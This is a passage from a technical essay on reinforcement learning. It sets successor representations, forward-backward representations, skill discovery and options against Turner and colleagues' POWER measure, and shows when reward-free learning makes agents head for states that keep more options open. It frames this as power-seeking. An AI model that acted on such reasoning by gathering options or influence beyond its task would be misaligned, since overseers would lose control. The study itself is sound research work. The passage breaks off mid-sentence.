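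Carvalho and colleagues use a slightly different convention that makes the link to POWER even closer. They start counting at the next state, so the random walker's row for the start becomes 0.5 visits to the hub, 5 to the dead end and 1.5 to each ending. Multiplied by $1-\gamma$, such a row adds up to 1 and becomes a probability distribution over future states, which they call a *successor model* and write as $\mu^{\pi}(s'|s)$. Turner and colleagues make the same adjustment when they subtract the initial visit and rescale the rest. POWER is therefore

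$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\pi} \sum_{s'} \mu^{\pi}(s'|s)\,R(s')\right]$$

An agent with one SR has the sum for one policy. To calculate POWER, it also needs the maximum over all policies.

### Why one table cannot measure POWER

Suppose that an agent has one SR and tries to find out which states are useful by averaging their values over many possible reward functions. If the expected reward is the same number $\bar{r}$ in every state, then

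$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^{\pi}(s)\right] = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,s')\,\bar{r} = \frac{\bar{r}}{1-\gamma}$$

because every row has the same total. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the average value is 5 in all six states. At the hub it is made up of 0.5 from the hub itself and 1.5 from each ending, and at the dead end it is 10 × 0.5. On the scale of POWER, both come to 1/2. Averaging therefore can't distinguish the hub from the dead end, however accurately the agent has learned its table. The argument doesn't require rewards to be independent, and it holds for any policy that the agent fixes before it learns the reward. If some states do have higher expected rewards than others, the averages will differ, but only because of where the agent expects rewards to be.

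The hub has more POWER than the dead end only because the agent can choose an ending that suits its goal. The random walker's SR leaves this out because it describes an agent that chooses endings at random, whatever the reward.

The omission can change what the agent does. Let the reward be 1 at A, 0.4 at the dead end and 0 elsewhere. The random walker's table gives a value of 3 to the hub and 4 to the dead end, so an agent that relies on it goes left. But an agent that went right and then straight to A would collect 9 from the hub onwards.

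This happens with many reward functions. With independent uniform rewards, going right is optimal for 72.5% of reward functions at $\gamma = 0.9$, but an agent that compares the hub with the dead end using the random walker's SR goes right for exactly 50%. Dividing both values by 10 shows that this agent goes right when the dead end's reward is below a weighted average of the other four rewards. The probability of that equals the mean of the weighted average, which is 1/2.

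Counting orders gives a similar result when $\gamma$ is close to 1. If the terminal states have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, right is optimal in 18 of the 24 orders, but this agent goes right in only 12. With rewards of 1, 98, 99 and 100, it goes right in only 6, because a reward of 1 at any of the three endings makes the hub's average lower than the remaining reward. The theorems imply that optimal agents tend to go right here, but an agent that has accurately learned the structure of the environment under a random policy may not.

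The agent can correct this mistake if it reaches the hub. The table's values for the three endings are exact, so an agent at the hub will pick the best one. If it keeps learning as its behaviour changes, the hub's row will come to reflect its new policy. Carvalho and colleagues call the values from an outdated SR a good first guess, which typically improves on what the agent had before. But here the first guess can make the agent always go left, so that it never reaches the hub and can't correct the hub's row.

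### The spread of a row

An agent might instead look at how widely its expected visits are spread. Dividing a row by its total gives a list of probabilities $p(s')$, whose entropy, $-\sum p(s') \ln p(s')$, measures the spread in units called nats. The entropy is 0 if all the visits go to one state and rises as they spread more evenly over more states.

For the random walker, the entropy is 0 at the dead end, about 1.31 nats at the hub and about 1.54 nats at the start. POWER at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 0.50, 0.75 and 0.78 for these states, so the two measures rank them the same way. This is encouraging because the agent can calculate the entropy without making up any reward functions.

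Unfortunately, the entropy depends on the policy. If the agent always goes from the hub to A, the entropy of the hub's row falls to about 0.33 nats, though the hub's POWER is still 3/4. A hub with only two endings has a lower POWER of 2/3, but its row would have an entropy of about 0.95 nats if the agent chose between them at random. The first hub's remaining entropy comes from counting the single visit to the hub itself. Carvalho and colleagues leave that visit out, which would reduce the hub's entropy to 0, the same as the dead end's.

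Even a uniformly random policy is not neutral, because it depends on how the designer divided behaviour into actions. If the hub had ten buttons, eight leading to A and one each to B and C, pressing them at random would give an entropy of about 0.90 nats. The agent's POWER would not change, since it could still reach any of the three.

High entropy can also come from chance. If we replace the hub with a lottery, where every action sends the agent to A, B or C with probability 1/3, every entry of the random walker's SR stays the same, and so does the entropy. But the agent can no longer choose where it ends up, so its POWER at the lottery is 1/2, the same as at the dead end.

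No other calculation on the same table would distinguish the hub from the lottery. The agent can invert the SR matrix to recover its one-step probabilities, since $(\mathbf{M}^{\pi})^{-1} = \mathbf{I} - \gamma\mathbf{P}^{\pi}$, but these are also identical for the hub and the lottery. To tell them apart, the agent would have to record which action it took. Carvalho and colleagues describe a version of the SR with a separate row for each action in each state. The rows for the three actions would differ at the hub but be the same in the lottery.

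### Changed rewards and changed routes

The policy matters even more once an agent has been pursuing a goal. Carvalho and colleagues compare two SRs for the same cell in a grid. Under a random policy, expected visits decrease with distance from that cell. Under the optimal policy for reaching a particular goal, expected visits fall only along the shortest path, so every cell off that path has an entry of zero.

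Suppose the agent in the six-state environment has been going right and then to A, because A had the only reward. Its row for the start now has 1 visit to the start, 0.9 to the hub and 8.1 to A. If the agent finds that A's reward has halved, it can immediately calculate the start's lower value by multiplying the new reward by 8.1. But suppose someone places it at the hub, where it finds that the way to A now leads to the dead end. It can correct the hub's row, but its row for the start will still show 8.1 visits to A until it makes the trip from the start again. If a new reward appears at B, it adds nothing to the start's value, however large it is, because the start's row has a 0 for B.

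Researchers use these cases to test whether people use something like an SR. An agent that plans with a full model of the environment should adapt to all three changes, while one that has stored only the values of its actions should adapt to none until it has travelled the whole route again. An agent with an SR should adapt to changed rewards, but not to changed transitions or to a change that requires a new policy later in the route.

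Ida Momennejad and her colleagues ran two such experiments. In one, 58 people played 20 games. In each game, they watched two sequences of three states, shown as images, that ended in different rewards. After people had learned which sequence was better, they saw only the middle and final states, with either the rewards or the connections between the states swapped. They then rated the two starting states. Either swap should have reversed their preference. People changed their ratings more after a swap of rewards than after a swap of connections. But they still changed them more after a swap of connections than in control games without a swap, which an SR alone would not predict. They were also slowest to respond after a swap of connections, perhaps because some were working out the consequences step by step.

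In the other experiment, 88 people who had learned the task chose their own way through the rooms of a castle. To test whether people simply learn about rewards more easily than about connections, the researchers added a condition in which a large new reward made a different choice best in the second room. The odds that a person switched their first choice were about 2.2 times as high after an ordinary change of rewards as after a change of connections, and about 1.9 times as high as in the added condition. The odds after a change of connections and in the added condition did not differ significantly. Momennejad and colleagues found that a mixture of an SR and step-by-step planning best explained the results.

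A larger study got a different result in the condition that called for a new policy. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, tested 520 people who drank alcohol, using environments with ten states and four paths. The 130 low-risk drinkers who searched a virtual apartment for cash adapted well to changed rewards, and just as well when a new reward lay on a path they had rarely taken. After changed transitions, they switched no more often than in the control condition.

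An SR learned under a random policy could produce this pattern because it keeps some expected visits on every path, whereas an SR learned while pursuing the best path would not produce it. Musial and colleagues suggest that people may have formed a random-policy SR in the first four trials, when the experimenters made them take each path once. They proposed this explanation after seeing the data. They could not rule out that people were planning with a full model but learning about rewards faster than about transitions, though a simplified random-policy SR fitted the choices somewhat better. If Musial and colleagues are right, a few trials of evenly spread experience at the beginning were enough for people to keep track of paths they later had no reason to take.

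## Sets of policies and the goals they cover

The random walker's successor representation (SR) undervalues the hub because the walker picks an ending without regard to the reward. An agent that has learned several policies can compare them once the reward is known and follow the one that suits that reward. How much this helps depends on which policies it has learned and whether it picks the right one.

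### Successor features

An SR has a column for every state, which is impractical for a robot whose joints can take any angle. In 2017 André Barreto and his colleagues proposed *successor features*, which add up a short list of measurements instead of counting visits to states. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describe this method and later ones in a common notation. ("Zero-shot" means that the agent must act well on a new reward at once, without further training or planning.) Let $\phi(s,a,s')$ be a list of $d$ features of a single step, such as how far a robot moved forward and how much it tilted, and suppose that the reward for the step is a weighted sum of them, $r = \phi(s,a,s')^{\top} w$. The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these measurements:

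$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\phi_0 + \gamma\,\phi_1 + \gamma^2 \phi_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the list of features for the first step, in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ are the lists for the steps after it. Multiplying the successor features by the weights gives the *action value* $Q_r^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w$, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The agent can learn $\psi^{\pi}$ by temporal-difference learning before it has a reward. It then needs only some examples of rewarded steps to estimate $w$ by regression. If the features only record which state the agent is in, $\psi^{\pi}$ is the version of the SR that has a separate row for each action.

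An agent with successor features for several policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ can combine them by *generalised policy improvement*. In each state it takes the action that has the highest value under any of the policies:

$$\pi_{\text{GPI}}(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

If the features and weights are exact, the combined policy does at least as well from every state as any policy in the set, and sometimes better than all of them. Suppose an agent in the six-state environment knows two policies. The first goes right and then to A. The second goes left from the start, but would go to B from the hub. Let the reward be 1 at B, 0.4 at the dead end and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma = 0.9$. From the start, the first policy has a return of 0 and the second has a return of 3.6. Going right and then following the second policy has a return of 8.1, so the agent goes right and then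 to B, which neither policy does from the start. If both policies went to A from the hub, the agent would assign going right a value of 0 and would go to the dead end.

Di Ventura and colleagues extend earlier results to bound how far the combined policy can fall short of the best one:

$$\lVert Q_r^{*} - Q_r^{\pi_{\text{GPI}}} \rVert \le C_1 \min_i \lVert w_r - w_i \rVert + C_2 \lVert r - \phi^{\top} w_r \rVert + C_3 \max_i \lVert \psi^{\pi_i} - \tilde{\psi}_i \rVert$$

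Here $w_i$ are the weights for which policy $\pi_i$ is optimal, $w_r$ are the weights the agent has fitted to the new reward, and $\tilde{\psi}_i$ is its estimate of $\psi^{\pi_i}$. The bound is small if the agent already has a policy for a similar goal, the features can express the new reward, and the agent has learned its successor features accurately. The constant $C_2$ is $2/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 at $\gamma = 0.9$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximum discounted return at this $\gamma$ is 10, so a misfit of 0.05 could reduce the agent's return by a tenth of the maximum.

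The features therefore determine which futures the agent can tell apart. If they record that the agent has reached an ending but not which of the three, the agent cannot represent a reward that differs between A and B. It will pick an ending without regard to the reward, as the random walker does, and on average the hub will be no more useful to it than the dead end.

### Forward-backward representations

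Generalised policy improvement compares a fixed list of policies, and the list would have to be long to contain something close to every goal. Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed *forward-backward (FB) representations* in 2021 to learn a whole family of policies at once, without features that someone has picked beforehand. A code $z$, a list of $d$ numbers, selects a policy $\pi_z$ from the family. The agent learns a forward function $F(s,a,z)$ and a backward function $B(s')$, each of which also gives $d$ numbers. It adjusts them until, as nearly as possible,

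$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') = F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s')\,\rho(s') \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^{\top} z$$

where $M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')$ is the expected number of discounted visits to $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data that comes from $s'$. When a reward function $r$ arrives, the agent averages over its data to find the code $z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[B(s)\,r(s)]$, and then follows $\pi_{z_r}$.

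For any code $z$, multiplying the expected visits by the rewards and summing gives the action value of $\pi_z$, which is $F(s,a,z)^{\top} z_r$. If the agent sets $z$ to $z_r$, then $\pi_{z_r}$ picks the action with the highest $F(s,a,z_r)^{\top} z_r$, which is the action with the highest value under $\pi_{z_r}$ itself. A policy that does this in every state is optimal, so an exact FB representation gives an optimal policy for every reward function.

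In the six-state environment, we can write $F$ and $B$ down explicitly. The code $z$ is the list of six rewards, $F(s,a,z)$ is the list of expected visits to each state under the best policy for those rewards, and $B(s')$ has $1/\rho(s')$ in the place for $s'$ and 0 elsewhere. $F$ is then in effect a table of the best response to every possible goal. In a large environment such a table would be enormous, so the method is useful only if the agent can compress it.

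FB training involves no task reward, but unlike a rat wandering through an empty maze, the agent repeatedly draws a code, treats it as a goal and learns to pursue it. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore call the training "pseudo reward-free". This training is also close to what calculating POWER requires. An agent with an exact FB representation could calculate the average optimal value that POWER rescales by drawing random reward functions, finding the code for each, and averaging the highest action values in a state. But nothing in the training leads the agent to calculate this average or to prefer states where it is high.

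### Whether one representation can serve every reward

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) examines when an exact version of the representation in Touati and Ollivier's *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* can exist, and whether training finds it. For any policy, the table of expected visits to state-action pairs has an inverse, so its rank equals the number of pairs, $|\mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A}|$. A product of $F$ and $B$ has a rank of at most $d$, so an exact representation needs at least one dimension for every state-action pair. With six states and three actions in each, it needs at least 18 dimensions. A robot with continuous joint angles would need infinitely many, which no neural network can have.

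Zheng and colleagues prove that, with fewer dimensions, there are always some reward functions for which the predicted optimal values are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. This rules out a single compact representation that predicts optimal values accurately for all reward functions. The theorem doesn't show that the reward functions with large errors are common, or that anyone would want to use them.

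Whether FB training converges is an open question. The forward function predicts where the policy will go, but the policy uses the forward function to choose its actions, so each changes as the other does. The usual proof that temporal-difference learning converges relies on every update bringing the estimate closer to a single fixed answer, and Zheng and colleagues show that FB updates do not always do this. In a test with three states and three actions, the predicted visit ratios were still off by about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps.

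Their alternative, *one-step FB*, learns expected visits only for the policy that collected the data. In the same small environment its errors fell below one ten-millionth within 40,000 steps, though it was aiming at an easier target. On ten sets of simulated robot tasks it scored 24% higher than FB on average, and it was best or nearly best of seven methods on five of them. The average returns on four of these sets, each with four tasks, varied a good deal:

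| Simulated robot | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 |
| Jaco arm | 10 | 22 |

One-step FB has the same weakness as the random walker's SR. It evaluates each action assuming that the agent will afterwards behave as it did when collecting the data, and Di Ventura and colleagues note that the method is not guaranteed to be optimal. If a random walker collected the data in the six-state environment, even a perfectly trained one-step agent would go right too rarely. A method can therefore do better on benchmarks while making less use of states that lead to many others.

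Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, kept the whole family of policies but changed how the agent learns its features. Their agent learns to predict its own future features under many different policies. They tested it on 65 tasks from 13 datasets, with and without camera images. On movement tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, it averaged 629 from images, against 456 for FB. When both methods received joint positions and similar measurements directly, the averages were 661 and 648. On goal-reaching tasks, the two methods were within about one and a half percentage points of each other. Scores depend heavily on implementation, so only comparisons within each paper are informative. For example, FB averaged 596 on the quadruped tasks in these tests and 246 in those by Zheng and colleagues.

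Bagatella and colleagues prove that their procedure gives an optimal policy for any reward if the agent predicts visits perfectly and if it has an optimal policy for every reward that is a weighted sum of its features. The main proofs that training improves those predictions also assume that a step from one state to another is as likely as the reverse step. No move in the six-state environment meets this assumption, because the agent can never go back.

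### POWER for an agent that knows only some policies

POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every reward function. Turner and colleagues point out in an appendix that this can give strange verdicts. Some policy has you pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define *suboptimal POWER* using a function $\text{pol}$, which takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best one that the agent knows about:

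$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\substack{R\sim\mathcal{D},\ a\sim\text{pol}(R,\gamma)(s),\\ s'\sim T(s,a)}}\left[\lim_{\gamma^*\to\gamma}(1-\gamma^*)\,V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma^*)\right]$$

Suboptimal POWER at $s$ is the expected discounted average reward that the agent collects starting one step after $s$, when a reward function is drawn at random and $\text{pol}$ selects the agent's policy for it. The limit is needed only for $\gamma = 1$. If $\text{pol}$ always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER. If it returns the same policy for every reward function, and rewards are independent and identically distributed, every state has the same suboptimal POWER, for the same reason that a single SR gives every state the same average value.

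This measure lets us ask what an agent gains by learning more about the hub. Suppose that it knows how to reach the dead end and one, two or three of the hub's endings, and never tries an action at the hub whose result it doesn't know. With independent uniform rewards, it can take the best of the endings it knows, so the hub's suboptimal POWER is 1/2, 2/3 or 3/4. A far-sighted agent goes right whenever the best of these endings beats the dead end, which has the same probability:

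| Endings the agent knows | Suboptimal POWER at the hub | Goes right, $\gamma$ near 1 | Goes right, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 67% | 65% |
| 3 | 3/4 | 75% | 72.5% |

This is the clearest case of reward-free learning making an agent more likely to head for a useful state. The environment and the distribution of the agent's goals are the same in all three rows. The only difference is that the agent has found more places it can reach from the hub, so more of its possible goals give it a reason to go to the hub.

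The result depends on the agent using its knowledge at the start as well as at the hub. The agent that relies on the random walker's SR always picks the best ending once it reaches the hub, so the hub's suboptimal POWER is 3/4 for this agent too. But at the start it underestimates how well it will choose later, so it goes right only half the time. Suboptimal POWER isn't enough to predict what the agent will choose, even though it takes account of what the agent knows.

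Where the agent has learned also matters. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which the number of actions in each state is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. At the start, half of these actions lead left and half right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that tries actions at random will soon know both final states on the left, but on the right it will almost certainly find only the fifth.

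With independent uniform rewards, the left branch has a POWER of 2/3 and the right branch 3/4. For the partly informed agent, the left branch still has a suboptimal POWER of 2/3, but the right branch has only 1/2. If this agent is far-sighted, it goes left for two thirds of reward functions, whereas a fully informed agent would go left for only two fifths. The agent's partial knowledge is correct, but it leads the agent away from the branch with more POWER. The number of actions only makes the effect easier to see, and a room behind a keypad with a long code would illustrate it equally well.

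The agent's suboptimal POWER at the starting state is 1/2 when it acts at random. It rises to 3/4 once the agent has learned about three final states, and to 5/6 once it has learned about all five. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited knowledge can gain power by improving its policies as well as by moving to a better state.

Robots that gather their own training data can end up with a narrow set of policies. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with FB representations and let it explore by drawing codes at random. Its data became less varied over time, and it rarely reached high speeds. When they added a penalty for unnatural movements such as dragging its feet, it explored even less, perhaps because the penalty favoured standing still.

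Hu and colleagues then had the robot aim most of its exploration at states that were rare in its own data. Across 17 tasks that required particular speeds, this method did better on average than the other exploration strategies, especially at the highest speeds. The policies also worked on a real robot without further training. But the method did worse than some of the alternatives on tasks that needed only a slight tilt of the body. Hu and colleagues had also specified which quantities to vary, speed for one group of tasks and body orientation for the other, so the wider coverage partly reflects their knowledge of what the tasks would be.

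An agent may also have a good policy and fail to select it. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) trained FB representations on a ring-shaped area, with most of the data near the inner edge. For rewards shaped like a square, two circles or a cross, the usual formula for $z_r$ mostly fitted the well-covered region and blurred the rest. They attribute this to the formula because a different code for the same trained representation recovered the shapes much better.

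Their method starts from the usual code and searches for a better one, using the FB representation itself to estimate where each candidate policy would lead. On 16 simulated control tasks, the average return rose from 592.5 to 627.2 without retraining or further contact with the environment. The return on one maze task rose from 165 to 225, but the gain was 1% or less on several tasks that FB already did well. In the terms of Turner and colleagues, the search improves $\text{pol}$ without adding policies. An agent's ability to pursue many goals depends on how well it looks up its policies, so researchers could underestimate this ability if they tested only the standard lookup.

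### The polytope of achievable visits

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) gives a geometric picture that helps to show which policies an agent would need to know to have all the POWER that its environment allows. Multiplying a policy's visit distribution by $1-\gamma$ makes its entries add up to 1, and the result is a point in a space with one dimension per state. Every point on the line between two achievable points is also achievable, because some policy that randomises between actions produces it. The achievable points therefore fill a *convex polytope*, a solid with flat faces and no dents, whose vertices (corners) belong to policies that don't need to randomise.

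From the start of the six-state environment, the polytope has four vertices, one for going left and one for each of the three endings on the right. The random walker lies inside it, halfway between the vertex for going left and the centre of the other three.

A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's discounted reward is proportional to how far its point lies in that direction. In any direction, some vertex lies at least as far as every other point, so every reward function has an optimal vertex. Each vertex is also the farthest point in at least one direction, which makes it optimal for some reward function. POWER is how far the polytope extends on average in a random direction, excluding the initial visit.

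Vertices correspond closely to the visit distributions that matter in the power theorems. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution *non-dominated* if, for some reward function and some discount rate, it is strictly better than all the others. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two neighbouring states can also alternate between them, but no reward function makes alternating strictly best. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that starts in the first state spends all its discounted time there if it stays, 10% if it moves to the second state at once and stays there, and about 53% if it alternates. The visit distribution for alternating therefore lies on the line between those of the other two policies and cannot be a vertex.

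For a fixed starting state and discount rate, the vertices are exactly the rescaled visit distributions that are strictly best for some reward function. This is an inference from the two definitions, not a theorem from either paper. It requires a fixed discount rate because the definition of non-domination allows a different rate for each distribution. An agent that had a policy for every vertex and always selected the right one would therefore have suboptimal POWER equal to POWER at that starting state, and would need no other policies.

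### What skill discovery finds

Eysenbach and colleagues call the search for the smallest such set of policies the *vertex discovery problem*, and know of no practical algorithm that solves it exactly. They ask how close existing methods of *skill discovery* come. These methods learn a set of skills without reward by making the states that the agent visits as informative as possible about the code $z$ that selected the skill. Formally, they maximise the mutual information

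$$I(s;z) = \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\rho(s\mid z)\,\big\|\,\rho(s)\big)\right]$$

where $\rho(s \mid z)$ is the state distribution of one skill, $\rho(s)$ is the average over all skills, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the first is from the second. The method can choose how often to use each skill as well as what the skills are.

The method favors skills that are far from the average, so the skills end up at vertices of the polytope. Each skill is therefore optimal for some reward function. All the skills the method uses are equally far from the average, and no achievable policy is farther.

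In the six-state environment, the method uses all four vertices, and the odds that the agent goes right rather than left are $3^{\gamma}$ to 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that draws its skills in these proportions goes right 73% of the time, before it has received any reward. If we replace the hub with a lottery over the same three endings, going right becomes a single skill, and the agent goes right only 50% of the time. Mutual information distinguishes the hub from the lottery, which no calculation on the random walker's SR could do. Going right counts as power-seeking under Turner and colleagues' definition, although the agent does so only because more distinguishable skills begin with going right.

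Skill discovery can also leave out vertices. Suppose that an agent has three buttons, each of which sends it to stay forever in room X, Y or Z with these probabilities:

| Button | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Third | 35% | 35% | 30% |

The method presses the first two buttons equally often and never uses the third, which is only about half as far from the average as the other two. But the third button is a vertex, and it is the best choice if only room Z has reward. An agent that picks from its two skills will reach room Z 10% of the time, compared with 30% if it pressed the third button.

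In larger environments, these methods can miss far more policies. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the methods find at most as many distinct skills as there are states, unless more of the vertices happen to be equally far from the average. The polytope can have up to $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ vertices. With ten states and four actions, that allows for more than a million vertices but only ten skills. Longer codes do not help, because the additional skills duplicate existing ones. An agent that learned successor features for its skills could recover some of the missing policies by generalised policy improvement, but it would not be guaranteed to recover all of them.

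Their main result, theorem 4.1, concerns the average of the skills. Suppose that an agent begins a new task with a state distribution $\rho$ and moves to another distribution $\rho^*$ to suit the reward. It pays for any reward that it still misses, and for the distance it has moved. If an opponent picks the reward function to make this cost as high as possible, the best starting point is the average state distribution of the skills, and the cost equals the mutual information:

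$$\min_{\rho}\max_{r}\min_{\rho^*}\left[\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]+D_{\text{KL}}(\rho^*\|\rho)\right]=\max_{p(z)} I(s;z)$$

The opponent can make the rewards so large that the agent has to move all the way to the best policy $\rho^+$, so the penalty is the distance to the farthest vertex. The average of the skills minimizes this distance. In the six-state environment, this average is a distribution that favours the hub's side by 73% to 27%.

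The theorem assumes that the agent can adapt in one exact step through the space of state distributions. It leaves out how the agent would collect data, estimate where its policies lead, or change a neural network to produce the distribution it wants. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of learning "somewhat unrealistic and idealized". The theorem's guarantee is also for the worst-case reward function, which may be very different from the ones people give the agent.

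### From competence to a model

Conversely, Jonathan Richens and his colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent that is good at many goals must know how its environment works. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can observe them fully, choose from at least two actions, and get from any state to any other. Each goal the agent receives is a series of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another. For every goal up to some length, the agent's chance of success must be close to the best possible. Under these assumptions, anyone who can see which actions the agent takes for which goals can work out approximate transition probabilities for the whole environment. The approximation improves as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often.

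In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. For example, one goal might require an action to lead to a certain state at most 30 times in 100 attempts, and the other might require it to do so more than 30 times. A competent agent pursues whichever goal it is more likely to achieve, and its first action reveals which one it chose. By varying this threshold until the agent switches goals, an observer can estimate the probability that the action leads to that state. The proof doesn't work for an agent that is competent only at goals it can reach in one step, because such an agent can succeed without a model of the transitions.

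The assumptions exclude the six-state environment, where the agent can't return from the dead end, and any other environment with a terminal state that represents shutdown. Successor features and FB representations are designed for rewards on states or single steps, not for series of subgoals, so doing well on those rewards doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. An agent that did satisfy them would have to know a lot about which states lead where, but it would have no reason to prefer one route over another until it had a goal.

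## Options and bottleneck states

Skill discovery produces policies that an agent can follow indefinitely. An agent that also learns when to stop can use a policy as one step in a longer plan, such as getting to a doorway on the way to something in the next room. Researchers call a policy with a stopping rule an *option*. Many methods for finding options without reward look for doorways and other *bottleneck states*, which many paths between other states must pass through. If bottleneck states also had high POWER, an agent that learned these options would learn to reach high-POWER states before it had any goal.

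### Policies with a beginning and an end

Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define an option as a triple:

$$o = \langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of states in which the agent may begin the option, $\pi$ is the policy it follows during the option, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it stops when it reaches state $s$. In the six-state environment, the option "go to A" could begin at the start or the hub. Under its policy, the agent would go right from the start and to A from the hub, and it would stop at A with probability 1. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step. Whenever an option stops, a higher-level policy picks the next one, so a walk of several hundred steps may take only a few higher-level decisions.

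The agent can also learn an *option model*, which records where an option is likely to end, discounted for the time it takes. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the model of "go to A" has an entry of $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for ending at A from the start, because the trip takes two steps. The agent can learn this part of the model without a task reward. The definition does not specify which options are worth learning.

### Where an option should end

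The states and transitions of an environment form a graph, and one approach is to cut the graph where few transitions cross. Ishai Menache and his colleagues proposed one such method, Q-Cut, in 2002. *Successor Options* (Tomar, Ramesh and Ravindran, 2019) explains that these methods produce options for moving from one well-connected region to another, so the options usually end at a bottleneck.

Özgür Şimşek and Andrew Barto instead used *betweenness*, the fraction of shortest paths in the graph that pass through a given state. If one open cell joins two rooms of 64 cells each, every trip between the rooms passes through that cell, and those trips make up about half of all trips between two cells. Their method creates options for reaching states with higher betweenness than the states around them.

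Other methods start from the successor representation (SR). Machado and colleagues describe *eigenoptions*, which come from the eigenvectors of the SR. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one for each state, that keeps its proportions when we multiply it by the matrix. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. Take a row of four cells and a random walker that steps left or right with equal probability, staying put if it bumps into a wall. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has the same number in every cell. The next two are:

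| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second eigenvector | 0.92 | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.92 |
| Third eigenvector | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

The second separates one end of the row from the other, and the third separates the ends from the middle. The agent turns an eigenvector $\mathbf{e}$ into an artificial reward for each step:

$$r^{\mathbf{e}}(s,s') = \mathbf{e}(s') - \mathbf{e}(s)$$

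The agent then learns the policy that collects the most of this reward, and stops when there is no more to gain. The second eigenvector produces an option that goes to cell 1. Reversing all of its signs gives another eigenvector, whose option goes to cell 4. The third eigenvector likewise produces two options, one that goes to the nearest end and one that goes to the nearest middle cell.

Machado and colleagues mostly use a standard test environment with four rooms in a square and doorways between neighbouring rooms. The second eigenvector there leads to diagonally opposite corners of the building. The agent passes through doorways on the way but doesn't stop in them.

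*Covering options* use the same eigenvector, but each option can start only at one extreme and end only at the other. In effect, the option adds a shortcut between the two states that are furthest apart. The method then recomputes the eigenvector with the shortcut in place and adds another option. Each round lowers an upper bound on the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every state.

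Tomar and colleagues group states with similar SR rows, which tends to put the cells of one room in the same group. Each *successor option* leads to the state whose row is closest to its group's average, usually in the middle of a well-connected region. In tests on four grid worlds, with 500 random pairs of start and goal in each, a version that adjusted for group size learned faster than eigenoptions or ordinary learning. But an agent that chose options as often as actions spent most of its time near the states the options led to, so they had it choose options much less often. Methods based on the SR can therefore lead an agent into a corner or to the middle of a room, neither of which is a bottleneck.

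### The discovery cycle

An agent that moves at random may take a long time to see enough of its environment to learn a good SR. Machado and colleagues therefore propose a cycle in which the agent uses options to collect experience, then learns more options from that experience. They tested the cycle in the four-room environment, in 100-step episodes that always began in the top right corner and were too short for an agent to visit every cell.

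In the first step of the cycle, the agent acts at random and stores every transition. It then learns an SR from all the transitions stored so far and turns the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue into a reward. This eigenvector would be constant if the SR were complete, but in a half-learned SR it is furthest from zero in the cells that the agent has visited most. The agent chooses the sign that makes those values negative, so the reward leads away from familiar places. Next, it learns a policy for this reward from the stored transitions, without acting. Finally, it defines the option, which can begin wherever there is still reward to gain and stops where there is none. The agent then starts a new episode, in which it picks an option 5% of the time and an ordinary action otherwise.

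In a run that Machado and colleagues chose as an illustration, the first option took the agent close to the passage between the two rooms on the right. The next led to further passages, and by the fourth episode the agent had entered all four rooms. The agent headed for the first passage because it was at the edge of what the agent had seen, not because it led to many places.

Over 100 runs, the number of steps the agent needed to visit every cell was:

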